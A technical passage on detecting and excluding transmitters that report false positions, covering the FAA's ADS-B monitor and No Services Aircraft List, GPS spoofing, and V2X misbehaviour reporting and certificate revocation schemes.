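|---|---|---|
| NACp (navigation accuracy category for position) | How accurate the reported position is | 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) |
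| NIC (navigation integrity category) | The radius of a circle around the reported position that should contain the aircraft | 0.2 nautical miles (370 m) |
| SIL (source integrity level) | The probability that the aircraft is outside that circle | 1 in 10 million per flight hour or per sample |
| SDA (system design assurance) | The probability that a malfunction on board makes the aircraft send false or misleading information | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

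NACp gives a 95% bound on ordinary errors. If the errors are normal and equally large in both horizontal directions, a bound of 93 m corresponds to a standard deviation of about 38 m in each direction, which a receiver could use as the declared error in a residual test. Such errors would exceed 370 m less than once in 10²⁰ reports. The SIL limit is far looser because it allows for rare failures that a normal distribution leaves out, such as a faulty signal from a GPS satellite. The covariance in an orbit report has no equivalent of SIL.

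Even rare failures add up in a busy network. The FAA's *ADS-B Equipage and Quality Performance Observed in the U.S* (2023) reports 2.56 million flight operations in the busiest month. If each had lasted an hour, a fleet that only just met the SDA limit would have sent misleading information because of a malfunction about 26 times that month.

### A wrong position under a good code

None of these codes comes from comparing the reported position with the true one. The GPS receiver calculates NACp and NIC from the arrangement of the satellites and the agreement between their signals. SIL and SDA describe the equipment, and an installer usually sets them once. If the installer chooses the wrong value, the transmitter sends that value with every position.

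The FAA guards against some exaggerated reports of data quality. According to the FAA's *Public ADS-B Performance Report (PAPR) User's Guide* (2018), a system that uses an uncertified GPS receiver must broadcast a SIL of 0, the lowest value. The guide also warns owners whose transmitters broadcast a better velocity accuracy than the FAA has approved for any position source.

Delay also causes error. The rules allow an aircraft to send a position up to 0.6 seconds after measuring it, without correcting for its movement in between. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 150 m in that time, which is more than the 93 m accuracy limit. This error is a bias because it always places the jet behind its true position.

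Reports can also be deliberately false. ADS-B messages carry no digital signature, so anyone with the right radio equipment can broadcast an invented position under another aircraft's address, with excellent accuracy and integrity codes.

Conversely, an aircraft may broadcast a good position with a poor code. The United States deliberately degraded GPS signals until 2000. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Operations* (2025), its current guidance for pilots and operators, explains that some older receivers still calculate their errors as if the signals were degraded, and so overstate them. When the satellites are badly placed, such a receiver may report a NIC or NACp below the required minimum even though its position is good.

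### How the FAA finds faulty transmitters

The FAA's ground stations send data to a program called the ADS-B Performance Monitor, which applies more than 40 checks to each flight and records every failure. The FAA calls an aircraft that fails "non-performing equipment", though the pilot can be at fault, for example by entering the wrong flight number or taxiing with the transmitter off.

The user's guide divides the monitor's checks into four groups: missing items, quality codes below the minimum, movements an aircraft could not make, and badly formed entries such as an invalid address. For many items, the monitor raises a flag only when the number of consecutive failures exceeds a threshold, so one garbled message does little harm.

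The movement checks are plausibility checks with wide limits. The monitor flags a position that changes by more than 400 m in a second, a speed above 300 m/s, or an altitude that changes by more than 200 m in a second. These limits catch a position that jumps, but not one that drifts. If an airliner flies at 250 m/s and its reported position moves at 290 m/s in the same direction, the report passes the checks but is 24 km wrong after ten minutes. Radar would show the error because it measures the position independently.

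The quality-code check tests only the code the aircraft transmits. A receiver that correctly reports a poor position therefore fails, while one that reports a good code for a wrong position passes. This check encourages owners to make sure the code is high, and only the other checks give them a reason to make sure it is accurate.

The FAA considers the cause of a failure. Aerobatic and crop-spraying aircraft often turn more sharply than their GPS equipment can follow, so they fail many checks. The FAA excuses these failures during that work but expects the aircraft to pass on the way there and back.

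Other countries are building similar tools. ENRI, Japan's air navigation research institute, developed a monitor in 2025 to identify aircraft in Japanese airspace that do not meet the surveillance requirement, and presented an update in March 2026.

### From the letter to the filter

The FAA introduced the filter in *Change to Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast Services*, published on 20 December 2017 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The filter took effect on 2 January 2018. The FAA said it would filter aircraft that broadcast improper addresses or wrong positions that could affect safety. It also reserved the right to filter an aircraft with a known problem that could reasonably be expected to cause wrong reports. The FAA can therefore exclude a whole group of aircraft with the same faulty software without waiting for each one to send a bad position,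 including some that never would.

The FAA normally contacts the owner before adding an aircraft to the list. According to *Removing an aircraft from the NSAL*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, FAA staff try to reach the owner by phone or email, and if that fails, they send a registered letter to the address in the aircraft registry. The owner has 45 days from the date of the letter to contact the FAA and agree on a repair plan, though the repair itself may take longer. If the owner does not respond, the FAA can add the aircraft to the list.

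The FAA can send an airline or other operator an automated report on its whole fleet, and the 45-day limit does not apply to these reports. According to a summary for an international meeting, FAA (2023), the agency asks only that the operator discuss the problems with it in a timely manner, as far as practical. This is convenient for an airline with hundreds of aircraft, but it sets no deadline for the operator to have a plan for each fault.

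The FAA filters by the 24-bit address that an aircraft receives at registration and includes in its broadcasts. Once an address is on the list, FAA computers discard the ADS-B data that carries it. Controllers can still follow the aircraft by secondary radar, in which a ground station sends a signal and the aircraft's transponder replies. The radar works out distance from the time the reply takes and direction from where the antenna is pointing, so a GPS fault does not affect these measurements.

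This fallback exists only where there is radar coverage. One purpose of ADS-B is to extend surveillance to places that had none, and controllers there would not see a listed aircraft at all.

A listed aircraft also stops receiving traffic information from FAA ground stations. These stations normally broadcast the positions of nearby aircraft that radar can see, and relay reports between the two radio frequencies that ADS-B uses. Without these services, the pilot receives the positions of fewer nearby aircraft. The owner must also get permission to enter airspace that requires ADS-B, as if the transmitter were broken.

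Other aircraft still receive the bad reports, because they pick up the broadcast directly and the FAA's filter only protects its own computers. David Gray, the FAA manager in charge of the program, acknowledged the risk in AOPA's *ADS-B* (2018) and said "there's nothing we can do about that". The filter protects controllers, who usually have radar as well, but not pilots who may have no other electronic source for the misreporting aircraft's position.

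### Getting off the list

To get an aircraft off the list, the owner has the fault repaired and then flies the aircraft to show that the repair worked. Since the aircraft is still on the list, the pilot must ask for permission in advance and give "NSAL Verification Flight" as the reason. Controllers will not see its ADS-B data during the flight, but the Performance Monitor will receive it. Afterwards the owner requests a free performance report from the FAA's website, and an inspector checks the result. If the aircraft passes, the inspector starts the process of removing it from the list, which can take up to 30 days.

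The owner of a filtered transmitter can use its reports to prove a repair because the FAA still measures the data that the filter keeps from controllers. This would be impossible if exclusion silenced the transmitter.

The procedure may keep a repaired aircraft on the list for a month after its reports have become sound. It may also readmit an unrepaired aircraft, because one good flight is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone. If a fault appears on one flight in ten, an unrepaired aircraft will pass a single verification flight 90% of the time and three in a row 73% of the time. The FAA can accept this risk because the monitor keeps checking the aircraft after its return, and excluding it again takes little effort.

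### How many aircraft fail

At the start of 2018, 48,589 US-registered aircraft had ADS-B transmitters. AOPA reported that slightly under 10% of the 35,548 certified fixed-wing general aviation aircraft among them were non-performing, as were more than 22% of the rest, which included airliners and home-built aircraft. The combined share was about 13%. AOPA's *Bad ADS-B?* reported that by 1 March 2020, two months after the requirement began, the share had dropped to 8%, or 10,475 of 129,736 US civil aircraft. It was 18% among experimental and light sport aircraft, whose owners may install uncertified equipment as long as it performs to the same standard.

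Far fewer aircraft are on the list. *PAPR Chase* (Croft, 2018), an article by an FAA writer, put the number at more than 400 in mid-January 2018. Most were foreign airliners with a common fault for which a fix already existed. The FAA expected the number of small private aircraft on the list to grow, and had nine inspectors and three analysts working full time on faulty transmitters. The share of flagged aircraft that the FAA lists is hard to estimate because AOPA's figures cover only US-registered aircraft, and most of the aircraft on the list were foreign.

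It makes sense to list only hundreds of aircraft when thousands are flagged. Most failures come from wrong settings, and many of these errors, such as a missing letter in a flight number, do not affect the aircraft's reported position. Excluding 8% of the fleet for such errors would remove a lot of good position data.

According to the FAA, its ground stations received about 12.5 billion position reports from 9,493 airliners in the two months to 9 April 2023. Of these reports, only 0.0255% had a NIC below the required minimum and 0.0110% had a NACp below it. Two years earlier, the share with a low NIC was 0.1687%. The FAA attributes the improvement to airlines gradually replacing the older receivers that overstate their errors.

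These results are better than the FAA has traditionally required. Each surveillance sensor must perform properly 99.9% of the time, which allows about 86 seconds of poor data a day, and 0.0255% amounts to 22 seconds. But a few aircraft did much worse than the average, including two airliners that met the NIC minimum less than 82% of the time. If each sent an average number of reports, these two out of 9,493 produced about 15% of all the reports with a low NIC.

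The FAA left out aircraft with known installation faults, typically 10 to 20 in each two-month period, so the full fleet was slightly worse than the figures show. More importantly, the figures are based on declared quality, so a report that was 5 km wrong but carried a good quality code was counted as good.

### An address that several aircraft share

A filter that works on addresses assumes that each address belongs to one aircraft. But some transmitters broadcast an address of all zeros or all ones when an installer has not entered the real one. The FAA found about one such flight a day. It always filters both addresses, which is an easy case because no aircraft should be using either.

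Filtering is harder when an installer enters another aircraft's address. If both aircraft fly at the same time, the monitor flags both, including the one with the correct address. The FAA can tell them apart from the registry, the flight numbers and where each aircraft flew, but the filter can't. If the FAA lists the address, it also excludes the aircraft with the correct address. If it doesn't, controllers may see the wrong aircraft or none. To fix the problem, someone has to find the aircraft with the wrong address and correct it, which takes time.

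An aircraft may also have more than one address. To protect their privacy, some US owners can get a temporary address that isn't listed with their name in the public registry. The FAA knows who holds each temporary address. It forbids owners from using one with a transmitter that performs poorly, and it can withdraw the address from an owner who misuses it. The aircraft must then broadcast its original address.

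Aircraft on the lower of the two frequencies can assign themselves a random address and broadcast that instead, provided the pilot has not asked for air traffic services. A filter set to the registered address would miss such an aircraft. The FAA's guide lists this anonymous mode among the reasons an owner's search for a performance report may find no flight. Missing these aircraft matters less than missing an airliner would, because their pilots are not asking controllers to separate them from other traffic.

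### A letter that never reaches the owner

Many private aircraft are registered to a holding company or a trust, whose address on file may be a mailbox that nobody checks. The FAA warns that the owner of such an aircraft may end up on the list after 45 days without knowing it.

In AVweb's *ADS-B Enforcement*, Sy Pinkert, an airline captain who flies his own Cessna, describes learning that his aircraft was on the list. He had modern equipment and assumed it worked until a Denver controller told him by radio that no ADS-B data was arriving. He requested a performance report and found that the aircraft was listed because of its SIL. The FAA's letter had either been lost or he had missed it. The SIL is a value that the aircraft declares, so failing that check is not evidence that its reported positions were wrong. An FAA representative told him that some transponders' default settings do not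 meet the requirement, and that a repair shop may restore those settings without telling the owner.

Cockpit equipment can usually show a pilot that a component has failed, but not that the aircraft's broadcasts break the rules. Pinkert adds that many controllers switch off the display of ADS-B data to reduce clutter, so they may not notice the problem either. The pilot's first clue may be that traffic information from the ground stations disappears from the screen.

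The remedy is to request a report regularly, but FAA officials have differed on how often. Gray thought once a year was reasonable, while James Marks, who led the team that deals with faulty transmitters, recommended every fourth or fifth flight for people who fly every weekend. Both suggestions require pilots to ask for information that the FAA already has. An automatic email after each failed flight would reach owners who have given an address, and would cost very little.

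### A dangerous fault that cannot wait

Forty-five days is too long when an aircraft appears on controllers' screens several kilometres from where it is. In 2018 AOPA reported that the FAA always tried to notify an aircraft's owner before listing it. The 2025 guidance allows the FAA to list an aircraft immediately and notify the owner afterwards when the fault is hazardous, such as wrong position reports. In rare cases the FAA can also issue a formal notice that grounds the aircraft.

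Controllers who notice a fault during a flight can act even faster, by telling the pilot to switch off ADS-B or leave the airspace that requires it. Of these steps, only switching off ADS-B protects nearby aircraft while the flight continues, because it stops the broadcast.

Turning off a faulty ADS-B transmitter can also do harm. In many aircraft the transmitter is part of the transponder and shares its controls. If the pilot has to turn off both, secondary radar no longer gets a reply and the collision avoidance system stops working, so the aircraft loses the fallback that makes filtering tolerable. In these aircraft, it may be safer to leave the transponder on, filter the data on the ground and warn nearby pilots by radio.

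### Jamming and spoofing

All of this assumes the fault lies with the aircraft. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach Earth, so someone on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with counterfeit ones (spoofing). An aircraft with good equipment may then report a false position.

Jamming is the milder problem for a shared feed because a receiver usually detects that it has lost its signals, and the aircraft then declares a low NIC or sends no position. In FAA data, once an airliner's NIC falls below 6, its most likely value is 0, which means that the size of the error is unknown. The FAA's traffic control systems do not use positions of such poor quality. They can use positions that fall slightly short of the minimum, but not to bring aircraft within 3 nautical miles of each other. The systems assess each report separately, so an aircraft's data becomes usable again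 as soon as its NIC recovers, and nobody has to put the aircraft on a list.

Spoofing can defeat this protection. If the counterfeit signals agree with one another, the receiver may calculate a false position and declare it accurate. A single spoofing transmitter tends to give every receiver in range roughly the same position *s*, so that aircraft *i* reports

z_i = s + e_i

and its true position has dropped out of the report. Two aircraft that are 20 km apart then appear to be in almost the same place. Peer agreement is useless here, because the victims confirm one another. Radar still shows the two aircraft 20 km apart, and an inertial navigation system, which tracks movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes, can warn a crew that the GPS position has moved when the aircraft has not.

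A low code alone does not identify its cause. The FAA lists older receivers, damaged antennas or cables, receiver faults and interference tests as possible reasons for a low NIC. Comparing several aircraft is more informative. If five airliners each independently had a low NIC 0.0255% of the time, all five would have one at the same moment about once in 10¹⁸ moments. When five aircraft of different types have a low NIC over the same town at the same time, they almost certainly share a cause rather than each having a broken antenna. That cause could be an attack, or it could be a poor arrangement of GPS satellites, which also affects everyone in an area.

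Putting these aircraft on the No Services Aircraft List would be a bad response. If an airliner spends 20 minutes in a spoofed area and then 30 days on the list, the network loses its data for more than 2,000 times as long as the data was wrong. The spoofing transmitter would still be running, so the next airliner through the area would report the same false position, and the FAA would have to list that one too. Before long the list would contain much of the traffic on the route.

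It makes more sense to exclude reports by area and time. Controllers can disregard ADS-B in the affected area, follow aircraft by radar and leave more space between them while the authorities look for the source of the interference. They can accept an aircraft's reports again once it has left the area and its position agrees with radar. The radar check is needed because some receivers may not recover until the crew restarts them. This plan is much weaker outside radar coverage, where controllers have to rely on pilots' radio reports and wide spacing.

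The FAA already disregards failures caused by aerobatic flight but expects good data from the same aircraft at other times. This is a precedent for excusing failures caused by interference, but that allowance would need similar limits. Without them, a faulty transmitter or a pilot deliberately sending false positions could go unnoticed among the aircraft affected by interference. Comparing each aircraft's reports with radar before it enters the affected area and after it leaves would find most of these cases.

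## Road vehicles: reporting false messages and revoking certificates

Cars that use vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) broadcast the time and their position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. Nearby cars and roadside units use these messages to warn drivers, for example about a car braking hard out of sight behind a lorry. As with aircraft, nearby receivers get the broadcasts directly, so no central computer can filter them on the way. But cars also sign their messages, and the network can revoke the certificates that make those signatures valid.

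*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the leading US design for issuing and cancelling these certificates. A risk assessment for the design covered systems that warn the driver but do not brake or steer. The main danger it found was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. V2X needs most cars to take part, so the network has to remove persistent sources of false messages even if none of them would cause a crash.

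### What a valid signature shows

Once the network has confirmed that a new device's model is approved, the device gets an enrolment certificate. It uses this to request pseudonym certificates, which contain no name or registration number, and signs its messages with those. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone holding an enrolled device's key and that nobody has altered the message since.

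A valid signature on a car's message does not show that the position in it is true. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, gives three reasons. Someone may be signing messages with stolen keys, malicious software may change the position before the car signs it, or the car may have a faulty sensor. In the last two cases, the car signs the false position just as it would a true one.

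### One false position, check by check

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports itself 3 m to the left of its true position. Where traffic keeps to the right, the reported position can be in the oncoming lane, so oncoming drivers get false collision warnings.

*Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021), by the European industry group CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, lists the checks a receiver can run. The shifted car passes three checks that need only one message, because its reported position is within radio range and on a road, and its speed is below a maximum.

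Other checks compare successive messages from the same sender. If the car's true positions are x₁ and x₂ and it adds the same shift s to both, the distance between the reported positions is

(x₂ + s) − (x₁ + s) = x₂ − x₁

and the shift has dropped out. The reported movement therefore agrees with the reported speed and heading. A Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from earlier messages, will follow the shifted path and find nothing wrong with it either.

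These checks can catch the start of the shift. A car travelling at 25 m/s moves 2.5 m between messages, so a sudden 3 m jump to the side makes it appear to turn 50 degrees. But if an attacker adds the shift gradually over ten seconds, the apparent change in direction is only 0.7 degrees, too small to stand out from ordinary position errors.

The receiver can also check whether two cars report occupying the same space. This works only if an oncoming car with V2X passes through the false position. If both cars are 4.5 m long and travel at 25 m/s, their reported positions overlap for about 0.18 seconds, long enough for roughly two messages from each. The most useful check is against the receiver's own camera or radar, which shows the car 3 m from its reported position. A receiver cannot make this comparison if it has neither sensor or if a lorry blocks the view.

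ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), the European standard for reporting such cases, sorts detectors into five classes. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the shifted car.

| Class | What the detector compares | Evidence it must supply | Does it catch a steady 3 m shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values within one message | The message | No |
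| 2 | Successive messages of one type from one sender | At least two messages | Only if the shift begins abruptly |
| 3 | A message and the receiver's knowledge of its surroundings | The message, and sometimes the local data | Perhaps, if the map shows the direction of each lane |
| 4 | A message and the receiver's own sensors | The message, and sometimes the sensor readings | Yes, if the sensors can see the car |
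| 5 | Messages of different types or from different senders | At least two messages | Yes, if another car reports the same space |

European messages also state a margin of error for values such as position, speed and heading. The simpler version of each check ignores this margin and returns pass or fail. An error-tolerant version uses it to calculate a plausibility score between 0 and 1, and the consortium found that this improves detection.

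As with satellites, a sender can hide a false position by overstating its error. With a radar accurate to 0.5 m, the 3 m residual is 2.7 combined standard deviations if the shifted car declares an error of 1 m, but only 1.0 if it declares 3 m. A safety application can limit this by ignoring positions with large declared errors, which are too imprecise to show which lane a car is in.

### How well the checks work

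A single failed check may be a mistake, so the receiver needs a rule for combining the results of several checks. According to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, the French research project SCA compared several such rules in a traffic simulator. The simplest flags a sender as soon as one score falls below a threshold. Another combines the latest scores with earlier ones. A third puts the sender in a "time-out" whose length depends on how serious the failure was, and meanwhile collects its messages as evidence. A fourth does the same, but all vehicles share their trust ratings.

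SCA also trained machine-learning models on the check results. Some of them did slightly better than the fixed rules. The best model, a network that uses the order of messages over time, was also the slowest. The threshold rule performed about as well as two of the simpler models, and the rule with shared trust came close to the best model. Even after the project rewrote the models in a faster programming language, they took about 800 times as long to run as the rules.

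The consortium favours the time-out rule without shared trust. The rule is quick, needs no training data and gives an attacker with many identities no ratings to manipulate. The consortium adds that the rule needs no change when someone invents a new attack, whereas a trained model may need retraining. This is too optimistic, because the rule can only combine the results of the checks it has. A gradual 3 m shift passes every check that relies on the sender's own messages, so detecting it requires a new check or a view of the car.

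Researchers often compare detectors on VeReMi, a public set of simulated message logs in which each attack is labelled. The original version has five kinds of false position, including a constant offset, and a 2020 extension adds many more. According to 5GAA, researchers had tested only 20 types of attack by 2022, all involving the regular messages in which cars report their own movement. Good results on these attacks are weak evidence that a detector would catch a false warning of ice on the road, which is a different type of message.

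A detector may also do well on VeReMi because it was trained on the same attacks. A fairer test would leave out one type of attack at a time, train the detector on the rest and measure how many of the omitted attacks it finds. The false-positive rate needs a separate test on real traffic, because simulated cars may not reproduce the errors that GPS receivers make between tall buildings.

Each car sends ten messages a second, so even a very low false-positive rate produces many false flags. A car with 50 equipped neighbours receives 1.8 million messages an hour. If its detector wrongly flags one correct message in a million, it raises about two false flags an hour. At the 10% rate in the Cologne simulation by Müller and colleagues, it would raise 180,000. The consortium therefore says that the central authority must be able to cope with false reports as well as missed ones.

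Field trials on real roads had begun by the end of 2021, mostly with the simple threshold rule, but had not yet produced enough results to evaluate. SCA had road-tested the checks that run inside the car, but had tested the central authority's methods only in simulation. There was also no assessment of how well the checks would detect a faulty roadside unit, although many cars may rely on the same one.

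### What goes into a misbehaviour report

When a receiver decides that a sender is misreporting, it can send a misbehaviour report to a central misbehaviour authority. Under the ETSI standard, the report must contain the original suspicious message, the certificate that came with it and the detectors that flagged it. The reporting car signs the report with its own pseudonym certificate and encrypts it so that only the authority can read it.

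The car sends the report when it next has a connection, which may be at home or in a repair shop. Because storage and connection time are limited, it may drop some reports or combine several observations into one. It does not wait for a verdict, and in the meantime each receiver of the suspect messages has to protect itself, for example by ignoring their sender.

The evidence lets the authority repeat the check instead of trusting the reporter. This works well when the suspected car's own messages contradict each other. If two signed messages place it at points 200 m apart within a tenth of a second, the authority can verify both signatures and calculate that the implied speed is impossible. The reporter cannot have forged the messages without the car's keys.

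It works less well for the shifted car, whose messages agree with each other. The best evidence against that car is a radar reading from the reporting car, which the authority cannot independently check. A faulty radar or a driver who invented the reading would produce the same report. The authority therefore needs reports from several cars, preferably with different kinds of sensors.

### Linking reports without tracking cars

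Cars change pseudonyms, for example every five minutes, to protect privacy, so several reports about one car may look like reports about several cars. The authority has to work out which reports concern the same car without being able to track everyone.

The US design gives each car at least 20 pseudonym certificates a week, all valid for the whole week, and supplies them one to three years in advance. An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, most of which would expire while the car was parked. The newer design needs only about 1,040 a year, but a car with 20 valid certificates can pose as 20 cars, which is another instance of the Sybil problem.

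To protect privacy, Brecht and colleagues divide the work among separate organizations. A registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates but cannot read the ones it passes on. A certificate authority creates them but does not know which car will receive them or which ones go to the same car. The registration authority mixes requests from many cars before forwarding them. In the project's trial version, it shuffled either 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.

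A car does not have to send a separate key for each certificate. It sends one public key, A = aG, where a is a secret number and G a fixed point on an elliptic curve, together with a function f. The registration authority can then calculate as many public keys as it needs:

B_n = A + f(n)G

Only the car knows a, so only the car can calculate the matching private keys, a + f(n). The certificate authority then changes each public key by a random amount, so the registration authority won't recognize it when the car uses it on the road.

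Two further organizations, called linkage authorities, make it possible to revoke all of a car's certificates together. Each starts with a random secret seed for the car and calculates a new one every week:

seed_x(i) = H(id_x, seed_x(i − 1))

where x is 1 or 2 for the two linkage authorities, i is the week, id_x identifies the linkage authority and H is a hash function. It is easy to calculate next week's seed from this week's, but practically impossible to recover last week's. From each weekly seed the linkage authority then calculates a value for every certificate j:

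p_x(i, j) = E(seed_x(i), id_x, j)

where E is an encryption-based function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. The certificate authority combines the two values into the linkage value that it puts in the certificate:

L(i, j) = p₁(i, j) XOR p₂(i, j)

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. p₁ reveals nothing about L without p₂, so neither linkage authority can recognize a car's certificates alone. The certificate authority sees both values, but without the seeds it cannot tell which certificates belong to the same car.

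Suppose the misbehaviour authority receives reports about two certificates and suspects that they belong to one car. It sends both linkage values to the certificate authority, which returns the encrypted values from which it made them. The misbehaviour authority then asks one of the linkage authorities whether its two values come from the same car, and the linkage authority can answer with just yes or no. If the answer is yes, the misbehaviour authority can combine the reports without learning whose car it is.

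Enough yes-or-no answers could still reveal a car's route. An authority that collected certificates at every junction in a city could ask about each pair and connect the sightings. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend that the other organizations limit the number of requests, require each to carry an authorizing signature and keep records for regular audits.

### From a decision to a revocation list

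If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, it gets a hash of the original certificate request from the certificate authority. The registration authority uses this hash to find the car's enrolment certificate and blocks it, so the car cannot get new pseudonyms. It returns only two encrypted references to the misbehaviour authority and does not reveal the enrolment certificate. The linkage authorities use these references to find the car's two seeds for the current week, which the misbehaviour authority then publishes in a signed revocation list.

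Any receiver with the list can calculate the car's 20 linkage values for the week and reject messages whose certificates contain them. The following week, the receiver calculates the next seeds and 20 new values. One entry on the list is therefore enough to revoke up to three years of certificates.

Publishing the seeds also lets anyone who has recorded the car's messages link those sent from the start of that week onwards, but not earlier ones. If the car keeps transmitting, anyone with enough receivers can follow it. A driver whose car's certificates are wrongly revoked therefore loses both the service and the protection against tracking.

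Two cars could also have the same linkage value by chance, in which case revoking one would make receivers reject some messages from the other. With 250 million cars and 40 certificates each per week, Brecht and colleagues expect about one such match a year. If fewer than 1% of cars are revoked, they estimate that a match will affect a properly working car less than once a century, so such a car is far more likely to be excluded by a bad decision than by a chance match.

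The length of the revocation list is a bigger problem. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kB. In a fleet of 300 million, 10,000 entries would cover one car in 30,000. If 1% of the fleet were revoked, the list would have 3 million entries, or about 120 MB. Sending it once over the 6 Mbit/s radio channel would take 160 seconds, even if the channel carried nothing else. A car passing a roadside unit at speed may be in range for much less time.

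Cars can help by passing the list to one another. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit was enough to distribute a list across the Zurich area within a few hours. They also suggest marking entries by place or severity, so that a car with little storage can keep only the entries most relevant to it. If it leaves out a revoked car's entry and later meets that car, it will still accept the car's messages.

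### How long others can still hear a revoked car

Europe has no linkage authorities and does not send cars a revocation list for pseudonyms. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium explains that ETSI's security standards do not support such lists, and that devices already on the road could not process them. Under the SCA project's protocol, the misbehaviour authority instead works with the body that issued the pseudonyms and the one that enrolled the car. The enrolment body puts the car on an internal blocking list and refuses it new pseudonyms, but the pseudonyms the car already holds remain valid until they expire.

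The delay therefore depends on how many certificates the car has stored. If the car restocks to a three-month supply once a month, others will accept its messages for another two to three months after the decision to refuse it new certificates. A smaller supply would shorten this period but require the car to connect more often. With the US supply, refusal alone could leave a misreporting car active for up to three years, so the US design needs a revocation list.

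5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) describes another option, in which the car stores its certificates in locked form and needs a new activation code for each period. To suspend a car, the network prevents it from unlocking the next set. Other cars don't have to download or search a list, but every car has to obtain codes regularly, even when nobody is suspended.

Researchers have also proposed broadcasting a command that makes a car's security chip delete its certificates. This may work well for a car with a broken sensor, but an attacker who controls the car's radio could try to stop the command from reaching the chip.

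| Method | Who has to act | How long others may accept messages after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Every receiver | Until the receiver gets the list, which may take hours or much longer in remote areas |
| Refusal of new certificates | The issuing authorities | Until the stored certificates expire, which may take weeks, months or years |
| Activation codes | The issuing authorities, and every car that needs a code | Until the current activation period ends |
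| Deletion command | The revoked car | Until the command reaches the security chip |

These delays add to the time needed to collect reports and reach a decision. 5GAA gives a week as an example of how long a full cycle of detection and remedy could take. These methods protect other drivers from a car that keeps misreporting, but they are too slow to stop its first false messages from causing a crash. The local checks have to deal with those messages.

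### False accusations and colluding reporters

Attackers can abuse misbehaviour reporting by deliberately sending false reports, which 5GAA calls slander attacks. If enough reports lead to revocation, an attacker can get a properly working car's certificates revoked without tampering with the car. Someone could also flood the authority with invented reports to use up its time and computing power.

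Counting reports is a weak defence because one car can sign them with different pseudonyms. Suppose the authority revokes any car that ten pseudonyms have reported. In the US design, an attacker with 20 valid certificates could meet that requirement alone. The authority could ask a linkage authority whether the reporters' certificates belong to the same car, as it does for the accused. The attacker would then need nine accomplices or control of nine more cars.

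Requiring signed evidence helps more, but some of it can mislead. An attacker could use a spare pseudonym to invent a "ghost" car that drives up to a real one and then claims the same position. Honest receivers will notice the overlap and report it. Their cameras will show one car where both claim to be, so the images will match both cars' messages. The authority would need to know which of the two had been visible earlier, or whether the ghost's certificate belonged to another car nearby.

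Colluding drivers could also outvote honest witnesses by submitting matching fake radar readings. The authority would do better to seek evidence from sources unconnected to the group, such as a roadside camera, and to treat reports from cars that always travel together as not fully independent.

The authority could also hold reporters responsible for false reports. 5GAA suggests this but warns that it must not expose reporters to more tracking than other drivers or penalize them for honest mistakes. A car with a misaligned radar may send dozens of false accusations without anyone intending it to. If the authority revokes the car's certificates, the network also loses the car's reports of its own position, which may be accurate. The authority would do better to disregard the car's radar evidence until someone repairs the sensor.

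### Remedies in proportion to the fault

5GAA argues that remedies should be fair to all drivers and proportionate to the damage. In 2024 it noted that the V2X systems then being deployed had no specified rules for when to use each remedy, so two cars with the same fault might be treated differently.

The mildest option is to keep monitoring and take no other action. 5GAA considers this reasonable if receivers can easily filter out the false messages, if the effect is slight or if the fault will end before the network can respond. For example, a car whose GPS receiver loses its position in a tunnel will have been sending correct positions for days by the time the authority has collected the reports.

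The next option is an update or repair. One car may need a visit to a repair shop, but if a whole model has the same software error, the manufacturer must find the cause and send every car a correction. Revoking all those cars' certificates would remove many accurate reports and produce a very long revocation list. Suspension is for faults that recur, endanger people, make the system unusable or result from an attack.

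5GAA also proposes rating a fault's severity by how much harm it can do, how hard it is for one receiver to detect, and how far and for how long it spreads. Suppose the 3 m shift causes unnecessary emergency braking, which counts as medium impact, and only cars with good sensors can detect it. The rating is low if one car has the fault for a day, but rises to medium if the fault continues for weeks.

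Only five of the 64 combinations get a high rating. A fault that injures people at one junction for weeks is rated medium because it affects only a small area. A fault with almost no impact is also rated medium if it is widespread, persistent and hard to detect. Treating these two alike seems wrong, since the first needs immediate action and the second can probably wait for a software update. 5GAA presents the ratings only as an example, and a network that adopted them could add a rule that any injury justifies suspension.

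Pausing the supply of new certificates suspends a car only once its stored certificates run out. 5GAA points out that the pause is no more effective than doing nothing if the fault ends before then. If nobody lifts the pause, it can also cut off a car that has already been repaired. For example, a car with a three-month supply could misreport for two months, be repaired, and lose service a month later.

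Readmission is also harder after a full revocation than after a suspension. A suspended car with locked certificates only needs a code to use them again. After a full revocation in the US design, the car has to go through enrolment from the beginning, because its entry on the list can't be undone. 5GAA lists four possible conditions for return: the passage of time, a remote test, an inspection by a technician, or the replacement of parts followed by a test. Time alone makes sense for a temporary fault, but it is no evidence that a broken antenna has been repaired.

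The SCA protocol similarly separates faults from attacks. It blocks a malicious car but only suspends a faulty one while the enrolment body and the manufacturer investigate. However, the authority has to judge intent from messages that may look the same in both cases. In doubtful cases, it could start with a suspension, which would be easier to reverse than a revocation and would protect other drivers equally well if it took effect as quickly.

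### What is in use in 2026

Signed V2X messages are already in use on some roads, but the system for excluding misreporting cars is much less complete. In January 2017, the US transport department proposed requiring V2X in new cars, but it never adopted the rule. The certificate system went through government pilot projects, and a company called SCMS Manager has overseen common policies for it since January 2021. Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to other research, so the certificate system could work without anyone finding misreporting cars and revoking their certificates.

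In Europe, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) preceded the reporting standard, which was first published in January 2023 and last updated in January 2026. The standard specifies how a car should write and send a misbehaviour report, but manufacturers decide when a car should send one. According to the standard, the European certificate policy postpones its requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release. Manufacturers can therefore build cars that send these reports before Europe has decided what the authorities must do with them.

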